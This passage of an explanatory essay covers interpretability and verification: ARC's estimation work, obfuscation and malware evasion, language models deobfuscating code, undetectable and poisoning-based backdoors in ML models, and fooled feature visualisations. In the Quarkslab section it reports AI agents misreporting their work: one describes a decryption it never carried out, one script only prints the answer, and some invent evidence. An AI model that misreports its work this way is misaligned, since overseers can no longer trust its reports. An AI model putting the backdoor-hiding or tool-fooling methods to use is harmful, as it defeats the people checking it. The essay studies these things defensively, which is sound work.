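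On a graph of a against b, these mistakes fill two thin wedges along the line a = b, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs come from a normal distribution that is the same in all directions, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that the wedges take up:

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

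ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether this amounts to full understanding. The method adds up, in bits, how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds 1 bit, and a fact with a one-in-2¹¹ chance adds 11. Each check on the weights adds bits if it could have turned out otherwise, and so does any surprise that remains about the network's real performance.

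| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Whether p or q is larger in each of the four one-neuron cases | 4 |
| That p and q agree to one part in 2¹¹ in both two-neuron cases | 22 |
| The gap between the estimate and the real accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

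ARC first rescaled the neurons to make the weights easier to compare. This works for any weights, so it requires no assumptions about them. The count is slightly high because the four comparisons between p and q follow from the four checks above them. Without those comparisons, the total would be 36.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing its weights. Nobody has measured those bits of optimisation for this network, so whether it qualifies is a judgement, even though the table looks exact. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to match p and q closely, which accounts for more than half the total, and it is fairly comfortable calling the network understood.

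Surprise accounting does separate an explanation from a complete list of results. In a list of all 3,481 sums for the modular addition networks of Zhong and colleagues, each correct answer adds 5.9 bits of surprise if it had a one-in-59 chance, for a total of about 20,500 bits. An explanation that derives the right answers from a few facts about circles would have far less total surprise. For the same reason, ARC wouldn't accept the case-by-case method above for a much deeper network. The number of cases grows exponentially with depth, and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

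### Five neurons out of sixteen

The next network ARC studied has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and produced estimates about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network.

It didn't get that far with a network of 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of the neurons are fairly easy to read. After the numbers 3, 8 and 5, four of them hold approximately these values:

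- Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, which is 8.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises the maximum, which is 0.
- Neuron 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number, which is 8 − 5 = 3.
- Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number before the latest. Without the 8, the maximum is 5, so it holds 0.

Neuron 1 resembles neuron 6 but leaves out the number before that. Between neurons 6 and 7, leaving out the 8 lowers the maximum from 8 to 5, so 8 must be the largest number and 5 the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that keeps a maximum of this kind for each of the ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

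Several neurons have clear roles that fit together into a working algorithm, which would be a good result by the standards of many circuit papers. ARC still doesn't count the network as understood, because most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and no known role. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the 22 hidden neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated ones. Most importantly, nobody could use the description to calculate that the accuracy should be about 95% and not 80% or 99%. The hand-built network shows how a network could do the task, but it makes far fewer mistakes than the trained one, so it can't explain those mistakes.

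In January 2026 ARC posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same computation. ARC said it would consider success on most of its larger networks a major breakthrough. The personal account of ARC's research from June doesn't mention a solution. Its author writes that, among problems that involve finding structure in trained weights and using it in an estimate, ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

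### A contest to beat sampling

The challenge for the 432-parameter network uses the weaker of ARC's two standards, which requires only that a mechanistic estimate be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation of the network. If the outputs have a variance of 4, sampling with 10,000 runs has an expected squared error of 4/10,000 = 0.0004, and the mechanistic estimate's squared error must be no larger than that with the same amount of computation.

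In the first version of the principle, the explanation could contain the answer, and the estimator would then just repeat it. ARC closed this loophole by making the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the network, with an explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network. The explanation would then be too short to list all the possible answers in advance.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes how to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The method calculates the first layer's averages exactly. If a neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, the sum is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. After the ReLU, its average is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. Later layers receive values that are no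 longer normal or independent, so the method tracks how they vary together and approximates the rest. For wide networks, this was more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares this work to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following what training does to the weights, to be much harder.

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited others to improve on the method. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and returns each neuron's average activation. Any method is allowed, including sampling. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, which counts as at least one half. Lower scores are better. For the first phase, AIcrowd raised the number of layers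 from 8 to 32, with 256 neurons in each (*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

The organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which accepted entries until 17 October 2026, they switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give methods like ARC's a better chance. The public scores from Phase 1 cover 50 networks, while the prize rankings depend on fresh ones, but the entrants' descriptions of their methods already show what kind scores well.

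*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) ran every network on the same 66,048 inputs, chosen without looking at any weights. The inputs are spread very evenly over a sphere and come in opposite pairs. For example, a function that returns its first coordinate has an average of 0 over the sphere. Random points give a slightly wrong answer, but with opposite pairs the errors cancel exactly. The 66,048 points give the exact average of every polynomial up to degree five, and a random network's output is apparently smooth enough for this to work well. The entry scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling. Its squared error was about 2.7 times lower, and it saved a third of the budget by multiplying matrices faster.

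*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is an entrant's survey of the published methods, made with help from a language model. It lists four teams that had built complete versions of this set of points. One participant had proved that, for an idealised infinitely wide network, no fixed set of that size with non-negative weightings could be more than about 0.02% better. Another team had improved on ARC's approach and cut the error of one version by 77%, but on the same networks its error was still nearly eight times that of the fixed points. A hybrid method in the survey used a calculation from the weights of the first layers to correct an estimate made by running the network on the fixed points, which lowered the error by 17.6%.

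The outcome depended partly on the networks' width and depth. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry compared formulas with plain sampling on networks of different sizes and found that they performed almost equally at the dimensions used in Phase 1. Formulas did better on wider and shallower networks. At a width of 1,024, they still beat plain sampling beyond 48 layers, so the 16 layers of Phase 2 should favor them, although the fixed points are harder to beat than plain sampling.

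The entries based on fixed points therefore meet the metric without any understanding of the networks they were tested on. They rely on the fact that, for random networks in general, evenly spread inputs give a good estimate of the average. But they don't explain why one network's average is higher than another's, and they depend on the untested inputs resembling those 66,048. Someone who knew the points in advance could build a network that behaves normally on all of them and badly elsewhere. Random sampling is harder to prepare for, though it would also miss a rare trigger.

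Methods that use the weights can also score well for reasons nobody understands. According to jamesrahenry, two teams improved the score about threefold by multiplying the result of a standard formula by roughly 0.992. They found the number by trial and cross-validation, and nobody had derived it.

A score identifies accurate estimates, but people have to read the methods to decide which are mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) anticipated this in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), which offer separate discretionary prizes for the ideas that most improve ARC's understanding. The guidelines say that ARC is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code.

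ARC had hoped to replace that judgement with a formal test. With a budget of n runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/n, so its total error over all budgets is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to make the total finite. If so, one could look for mechanistic estimators just by looking for finite totals. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that this won't work. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture, and sampling at evenly spread points often achieves a finite total without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues still believe in the matching sampling principle, but its central word, "mechanistic", has only an informal definition.

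### Explanations no person can read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants algorithms, rather than people, to read the explanations its estimators would use. It believes neural networks generally contain mathematical structures too complex for anyone to understand in full. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines an explanation in a formal language that may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. One algorithm would use it to calculate, for example, the chance of a catastrophic output. Another would write the explanation during training by recording structure as it appears, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

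There is a good argument for accepting explanations that people can't follow. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely a disaster is, and a correct figure is useful even if nobody can follow the calculation. People already trust verifiers to certify circuits, so few would read through the cases a verifier checked. The only explanations ARC has completed by hand are for networks with at most 32 parameters, which suggests that insisting on readable explanations could mean having none for large models.

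But a verifier's proof has to follow fixed rules, and a program can check every step. A mechanistic estimate has no such rules yet. If nobody can read the explanation or formally define what makes it mechanistic, a user can't directly tell whether it describes the network's structure or hides a clever form of sampling. Testing the estimates against reality works for averages, as in the contest, but not for a one-in-10¹⁸ catastrophe, the kind of case ARC wants the method for.

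The counterexample to ARC's own conjecture shows that checking isn't always enough, even when formal rules exist. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so the stated conjecture was certainly false. But this check couldn't show whether the counterexample used a loophole in the wording or revealed a real obstacle, or whether it also threatened the matching sampling principle. Hilton and colleagues had to study it to answer those questions, and they concluded that the obstacle was real and the principle was safe.

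The same problem affects the figure for catastrophes. Someone has to build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Even an accurate estimate of how often the detector flags an output would then leave out the catastrophes it missed.

If only an algorithm can read an explanation, people can use it only to answer the questions they think to ask. A person who understands a program can also notice what doesn't fit, as Porras and colleagues did with two Conficker requests.

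## Mechanisms built to resist analysis

Most of the tests so far are designed for accidental gaps in an explanation. If a thousand random inputs reveal no mismatch, mismatches are probably rare, and analysts can often accept rare mismatches. This reasoning is unreliable when someone wants the analysis to fail, because an opponent who knows the analyst's methods can put the important behaviour where those methods are weakest, as the organisers of md15 did when they hid a jump in padding. For each piece of evidence, the analyst has to ask whether an opponent could have produced it even if the explanation were wrong.

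### Ways to disguise a program

Protected programs often combine several kinds of obfuscation:

| Kind | What the obfuscator does | Effect on the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Layout changes | Removes names and debugging information | Nothing indicates what a function is for |
| Encoded data | Stores text and constants in a coded form that the program decodes as it runs | Searching the file for strings finds little |
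| Disguised arithmetic | Replaces short calculations with long equivalents | Simple formulas look complicated |
| False branches | Adds conditions that always have the same result | The analyst reads code that never runs |
| Control-flow flattening | Cuts a function into blocks and adds a dispatcher that picks the next one | The listing no longer shows the order of the steps |
| Packing and just-in-time code | Stores the real code in encrypted or coded form and rebuilds it in memory | Static analysis reaches only the code that does the rebuilding |
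| Virtualisation | Translates the code into an invented instruction set and adds an interpreter for it | The analyst has to work out the instruction set first |

A false branch needs a condition whose result the obfuscator knows and the analyst doesn't. Tkachenko and colleagues gave language models a function, one version of which repeatedly checks whether x(x − 1) is even. It always is, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. GPT-4o assumed the check could fail, and the main part of its reconstruction was a function containing only a comment.

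Malware authors also interfere with the analyst's tools. Anti-disassembly code makes a disassembler decode the wrong instructions. Anti-debugging code checks for a debugger and changes the malware's behavior if it finds one. Sandbox evasion code does the same for sandboxes, the isolated machines on which analysts run samples.

Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low proposed three measures of obfuscation in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997). Potency is how much harder a program becomes for a person to read. They calculate it as

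E(P′)/E(P) − 1

where P is the original program, P′ is the obfuscated one and E is some measure of complexity. If E counts branches and a function goes from 4 branches to 12, the potency is 2. Resilience is how well the change withstands an automatic tool, counting both the work of writing the tool and the time and memory it needs. Cost is the extra time and memory that the obfuscated program uses.

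An obfuscating change can do well on one measure and badly on another. A thousand copies of the check on x(x − 1) make a function look far more complex, but a tool with one rule for that formula can remove them all. Deleting variable names adds no branches and no runtime overhead, yet no tool can recover the original names from the file.

All three measures concern effort, and an analyst's effort also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Someone who only wants to know which server a program contacts may be able to run it and watch its network traffic, however potent the obfuscation is.

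### What expert analysts find hard

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, interviewed 24 expert analysts from 15 companies and asked which technique gave them the most trouble. Nine named obfuscation, six anti-disassembly, three anti-debugging and two sandbox evasion. The questionnaire listed obfuscation and anti-disassembly as one option, and the researchers separated them afterwards using the interview responses, so the split between nine and six depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

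Yong Wong and colleagues also reviewed 45 research papers on countermeasures. Nineteen dealt with obfuscation and 19 with sandbox evasion, but only two with anti-disassembly. Sandbox evasion bothers experts less than the number of papers suggests, because they can switch to a real machine or a debugger. It is more surprising that obfuscation is still their most common complaint after so much research. Yong Wong's team suspects that something keeps the research tools out of everyday use, but didn't establish what.

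The interviews also show that experts seldom undo a protection completely. Fifteen experts run a sample until it stops, find the check that stopped it, change a value in the debugger and let the program continue. Five skip the checks and start the program at the function they care about. Eight wait until the malware has unpacked or decoded itself, then copy the result from memory.

These shortcuts limit what the analyst can claim. Forcing a program past a check shows what it can do afterwards, but not necessarily when the check would pass. It can also put the program into a state it would never reach on its own. One analyst explained that later stages of an attack may arrive from the attacker's server, perhaps after four days, so even a perfect account of the first file would leave them out.

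### Language models on obfuscated programs

In March 2025, Tkachenko and colleagues at Promon, which sells software protection, tested commercial models on obfuscated code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed the false branches without help, and several models reversed control-flow flattening. None recovered the function when the researchers combined those two techniques with disguised arithmetic.

A year later, a model could handle some combinations. For Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*, researchers at the security software company Elastic took one small program that checks a password and protected it in 21 ways with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. In April 2026 they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password without running the program. Two attempts hung. Of the other 20, the model solved eight:

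| Protection | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 |
| One technique | 4 of 6 |
| Two techniques | 3 of 6 |
| Heavier combinations | 0 of 7 |

The unprotected program took about two minutes and cost $0.43, while one virtualised version took 25 minutes and cost $6. A second instance of the same model supervised the attempts, scored them and stopped those that seemed stuck. The supervisor stopped ten of the 12 failed attempts after the model had spent only a few dollars, so the model might have solved some of them with more time. When the researchers applied the most aggressive settings to six of the protected versions the model had solved, it solved all six again, at up to 4.5 times the cost.

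The researchers then used the same model to develop protections against itself. One protection wrapped the program in 100,000 layers of encryption. The finished program runs in about 55 milliseconds. The model understood how the layers worked, but it could only read the program, not run it, so it spent 56 minutes reimplementing the decryption and reached the $10 limit.

Elastic Security Labs also hid the password check inside a working encryption program. This design is more worrying for anyone who relies on a written analysis. Without a hint, the model described the encryption program accurately and stopped without detecting anything odd. When told that the file contained a hidden check, it detected an anomaly but dismissed it. The researchers had read the model's reasoning after each failed version and revised the design until it worked, so this isn't a fair sample of disguises, but an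 attacker could refine one the same way. They expect a skilled person to recognize the trick within five minutes, but didn't test that.

*CREBench* (2026), an academic benchmark from the same month, tested eight models on cryptographic programs and was not designed to measure obfuscation. The best model scored 64 points out of 100 and the human experts scored 92, so some failures on protected code may reflect the difficulty of the underlying task. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), another academic benchmark from that month, reports that reasoning ability and knowledge of the field matter more for deobfuscation than model size.

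Quarkslab, a security company that designs software protections, gave agents more freedom in a trial it began after a customer declared obfuscation obsolete. The agents had 80 minutes to recover hidden text from programs and write a script that extracts it, and they could use emulators and debuggers. Most used Claude Opus 4.6 and later Opus 5. Typically, an agent found the decoding routine, copied it into Python and ran it, much as human experts let malware decode itself.

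Quarkslab says that it never saw an agent defeat a protection instead of going around it. One of its own examples suggests otherwise. An agent extracted this formula for each hidden byte:

(((A OR NOT x) AND C) + ((x OR B) AND D)) XOR E

It then tested whether the result depended on x, and found that it didn't. This can happen, for example, if A and B are 0 and C and D are both 12. When x is 10, the two parts of the sum are 4 and 8, and for any other x they still add up to 12, because each binary digit of 12 goes into exactly one part. Finding that x is irrelevant simplifies the disguised arithmetic.

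Quarkslab reports no success rates and has a commercial reason to conclude that obfuscation still works, but its evidence of false reports by agents is useful anyway. In one workspace, an agent found a file with the answers, returned them and described a decryption it had never carried out. One script supposedly emulated the program but only printed the answer. Some agents found Quarkslab's protective code suspicious and described the harmless test program as spyware, sometimes inventing evidence. The agents sounded equally confident in true and false reports.

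A correct answer and a convincing explanation are therefore weak evidence that the analyst, human or machine, reached the answer in the way the explanation describes. A reviewer could test this by changing the hidden text, rebuilding the program and running the script on the new file. The script that only printed the old answer would fail.

### Theoretical limits of obfuscation

Quarkslab regards any program that contains everything needed to produce its secrets as breakable in principle. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak et al., 2001) proves the narrower claim that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program. Under perfect obfuscation, having the code would teach an efficient analyst nothing beyond what anyone could learn by feeding the program inputs and reading the outputs.

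The argument uses two programs that share two long random secrets, α and β. Program A returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program B takes another program, runs it on α and returns 1 if the output is β. Anyone who has the code of both can give A to B and get 1. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because an obfuscated A still returns β for α.

Now suppose that someone can only send inputs to A and B. They have no code for A to give to B, and they would have to guess α to see A return anything but 0. If α has 128 binary digits, each guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right, so to them A looks like a program that always returns 0. The code therefore reveals something that the outputs don't. Barak and colleagues then combined the pair into a single program with the same property.

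This proof doesn't give analysts a method for understanding malware, because it concerns specially constructed programs. Obfuscation can still hide the secrets in other programs, such as simple password checks, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Cryptographers have also pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same outputs on every input, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one was obfuscated. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build this from established assumptions, although it is far too slow for ordinary software. If a program were obfuscated this way, an analyst could know exactly what it computes and still be unable to tell which of two algorithms its author wrote.

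In work published from 2008 onwards, Roberto Giacobazzi described obfuscation by its effect on program analysis. Automatic analysers usually track a simplified version of each value, such as whether it is positive or negative. Giacobazzi calls an analysis complete for a program if this simplification loses nothing that matters to the answer (a different meaning from circuit completeness). In his account, obfuscation works by making the analysis incomplete.

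Suppose an analyser tracks only signs and is given that x is positive. If the program returns x, the analyser can report that the result is positive. If an obfuscator replaces x with (x + 7) − 7, the analyser has to report "unknown", because a positive number minus a positive number could have either sign. An analyser that tracks ranges can still report that the result is positive. If x lies between 1 and 10, then x + 7 lies between 8 and 17, and subtracting 7 gives the original range.

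A program resists particular methods of analysis, so a report that "the analysis found nothing" needs to specify the method. If the opponent knows which method the analyst will use, applying a second method with different simplifications is more useful than applying the first more thoroughly.

### A payload that only the target can unlock

In August 2012 the security company Kaspersky Lab asked the public for help with an encrypted payload in Gauss, spyware that it had found mostly in the Middle East. Kaspersky's analysts understood the decryption code, which collects the names of folders and installed programs on the computer, hashes combinations of them and compares the results with a stored value. Only the right combination gives the key. The analysts tried millions of combinations without success, and nobody appears to have published a decryption since.

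Running the program decrypts Elastic's 100,000 layers, because the file contains everything needed to do so. The key to Gauss's payload exists only on the target's computer, so reading the code more closely wouldn't reveal it. An analyst can correctly label every byte of the payload as encrypted data and still not know whether it steals files or destroys machinery.

Analysts also know less about Gauss than Alex knew about Jane Street's network. Alex knew that the right phrase would produce a positive number, but analysts of Gauss know neither the trigger nor what it would set off.

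They can still make some precise claims. Anyone can run the same check on a particular computer, and if no combination matches, the payload will stay locked there as long as the relevant names don't change. That result justifies telling the computer's owner not to worry about this payload, but it doesn't show that the payload is harmless.

### Networks that are hard to read by accident

Some analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues regard unusual programming languages as an evasion technique. Programs written in Go or Rust are harder to analyze than compiled C, although the languages' designers weren't trying to make analysis harder.

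Ordinary trained networks are hard to read in much the same way. Accidental connections and neurons with several unrelated roles are serious obstacles, but nobody designed them to hinder analysis. There is no particular reason to expect dangerous behaviour to be in the unreadable parts, and improvements in tools last because no opponent adapts to them. Researchers can also test a method on randomly chosen parts of a network and expect the rest to be broadly similar.

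None of this holds for a network that someone has altered on purpose. In an intermediate case, developers train a network to score well on an interpretability tool. Training may then reward changes that fool the tool, even if the developers only wanted a safer network.

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered image classifiers so that a neuron responded normally to photographs, but its visualisation showed an unrelated picture of their choice. One version added a small circuit that distinguishes synthetic images from natural ones and changes the neuron's response accordingly, much as some malware changes its behaviour when it detects a sandbox.

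Someone who examined the whole network might notice the extra circuit. In 2024, Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues manipulated visualisations without adding any parts to the network. They changed only its weights, with little effect on its accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered network. Through most of its layers, it processed visualisations quite differently from photographs of the same category. A visualisation can therefore mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network, though it is then unlikely to show a picture that somebody chose in advance. In both cases, the analyst should check the visualisation against photographs. If it suggests that a neuron detects wheels, photographs of wheels should activate that neuron more than other photographs do. The altered neurons would fail this test, because they still responded to photographs as they had before the alteration.

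### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An analyst can at least compare a visualisation with the neuron's normal behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a dishonest trainer could hide a mechanism so that an analyst would find no trace of it. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by changing the application very slightly.

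The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody else can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. If part of an application contains a valid signature of the rest, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, whether by testing it or by reading its weights.

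However, someone who reads the weights may notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The bank's analyst could then fully understand the mechanism and have good reason to reject the classifier without being able to trigger the bad behaviour. A test of understanding should therefore not require the analyst to demonstrate that behaviour in this case.

Their second construction hides the mechanism itself. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, which decides according to the sign of

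Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input. An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure on the same data, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn. A cosine of 72°, which is 0.31, becomes a cosine of 252°, which is −0.31. All the terms change sign, so the sum does too, and the decision is reversed.

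Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size. The proof also covers efficient interpretability methods that nobody has invented yet. So no practical examination of the weights can show that an untrusted trainer left no backdoor in this kind of network.

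The theorem rules out only one negative claim, about one type of network, and it assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard. It doesn't prevent anyone from explaining how the network handles ordinary loan applications. Most modern networks continue to train their first layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't know whether the hidden regularity would survive that training. Once someone uses the backdoor, it is easy to copy, because subtracting the original input from the altered one reveals the key.

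### Whether the assumptions still hold

That problem is to distinguish numbers with the hidden regularity from truly random ones. It is at least as hard as finding nearly the shortest steps between points in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on lattices, and Anthropic shared new results about them in November 2026.

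The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes cryptography faster. For a fixed number of components, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. This growth is faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than exponential. Attacking the current standards would still take many more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) likewise concludes that the algorithm doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

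Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which the Cryptography Incident Review Group counts as meaningful evidence that they are secure. Goldwasser and colleagues assume hardness for arbitrary lattices, not just structured ones, so their assumption appears to stand. There are also new attacks on structured lattices for ordinary computers, which use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. These attacks run in slightly less than exponential time, which is still much too slow to contradict an assumption about efficient algorithms.

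The signature construction needs an even weaker assumption, that one-way functions (easy to calculate but hard to reverse) exist. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the affected systems. They said the new post-quantum standards, which include signature schemes, are not affected. A dishonest trainer can use any signature scheme that remains secure. If a backdoor already relies on a broken scheme, outsiders could forge signatures and trigger it.

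Other assumptions are harder to judge. The 2021 construction of indistinguishability obfuscation relies partly on elliptic curves, and Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed whether their findings concern these. Goldwasser and colleagues' version for ReLU networks depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph. Nothing in the announcements bears on that problem.

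### Backdoors learned from examples

The constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many attackers could only insert bad examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this restriction weakens such attackers if the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on those examples.

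The proof treats training as a learning algorithm. If a network can learn the trigger rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a second network that recognises the triggers about as well. An attacker can't use training to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor fails to respond to 5% of them and wrongly responds to 1% of other inputs. If the defender's network had the same error rates, it would misclassify 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4% of all inputs.

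Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the secret was designed to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The result offers limited reassurance to someone inspecting a single suspicious model, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which are usually the hardest thing to get. It also doesn't address how to detect that a backdoor exists. The defender ends up with another trained network, which can predict which inputs are triggers without anyone being able to say what those inputs have in common. It would therefore pass a test of prediction but not one that requires an explanation.

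Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to protect a client when a backdoor is impossible to detect. A client who only needs computing power can supply the random numbers for training and require a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them, although producing the proof takes far more work than the training. For a finished network, the client can run it on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This cancels the effect of small, carefully chosen changes to the input, but only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design the backdoor to respond to a larger change.

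## Blind tests and outside review

When nobody else understands a mechanism, reviewers can't check an analyst's explanation against a correct answer, but they can test the analyst. Someone else builds a program or network with a known mechanism, keeps the mechanism secret and sees whether the analyst finds it. If the analyst's method usually finds these planted mechanisms, it deserves more trust when it reports one that nobody planted. Analysts can't support a claim that there is nothing to find with a method that usually misses planted mechanisms.

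### Contests with a known answer

Reverse engineers compete in blind tests at capture-the-flag contests. The organisers know the secret string, so they can check an entry at once, however the team found it. A keygen is almost as quick to check, since anyone can run it on a few usernames and test the keys it produces. The contestants also don't choose the problem, so they can't pick one that suits their tools.

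Jane Street's puzzle was one such contest for networks, and there are smaller ones. Alejandro Acelas designed three practice challenges in which entrants submit a labelling function or a file of weights, and a website scores the submission on held-out data. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers a small trained network each month, and readers try to work out its algorithm. One of the networks counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

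In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posted two challenges because he thought interpretability researchers too often picked problems they already knew they could solve. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (Casper, 2023) describes the first network, which labelled each image of a handwritten digit as 0 or 1 by comparing it with one fixed image. Very similar and very different images got a 1, and those in between got a 0. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for the fixed image and "anti-detectors" for its opposite, and their account held up well under causal scrubbing. But Casper had published the fixed image as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule just by playing with the model.

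### Solved with an asterisk

The second network was a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper's rule starts with a score of 0 and changes it in four steps:

- Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
- Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
- Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, add the remainder and subtract 5.
- Add 5.5 if the score is now below −3 and x + y is less than 133.

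The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 4 and y = 9, the score changes to 3, then 1, then −4, and finally 1.5, so the label is 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, found nothing like Casper's rule in the network. They first simplified the network by fixing its attention patterns, which left 92.9% of its answers unchanged. In this version, each number adds a learned amount to each of two totals, and the network outputs 1 only if both totals pass a threshold. They concluded that the network had mostly memorised the shapes of the regions with each label and filled the gaps between training examples, so nobody could feasibly recover Casper's rule from its weights. When they replaced everything in the full network that was irrelevant according to their account, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points.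 Casper declared the challenge solved, but with a qualification, because he had asked for the rule and they had not recovered it.

The rule describes how Casper labelled the data, which is different from how the network works. The network gets 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs right, so the rule predicts the wrong output for about 180 pairs. In an ordinary contest program, the check the organisers wrote is the code that runs, but a trained network may have learned something else that gives nearly the same labels. Requiring the original rule could therefore fail someone who understands the network and, as the first challenge showed, pass someone who never looked inside it. Requiring a mechanism and testing it by intervention is fairer, but somebody then has to judge the evidence, so the contest can no longer check answers instantly.

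This also creates an easy excuse, since anyone who can't find a rule can say there isn't one. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's conclusion is credible because they described what the network does instead and tested that description. But their description is incomplete. Casper wanted to know why the network's mistakes lie near the curved boundaries between regions, and an account that is off by several percentage points can't explain mistakes on 1.4% of pairs. Another researcher later argued that the network does contain a coherent algorithm, which sorts the values of x by the pattern of labels that each produces as y increases. That researcher wasn't certain of it either, and saw no clear way to check it.

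### Networks with known circuits

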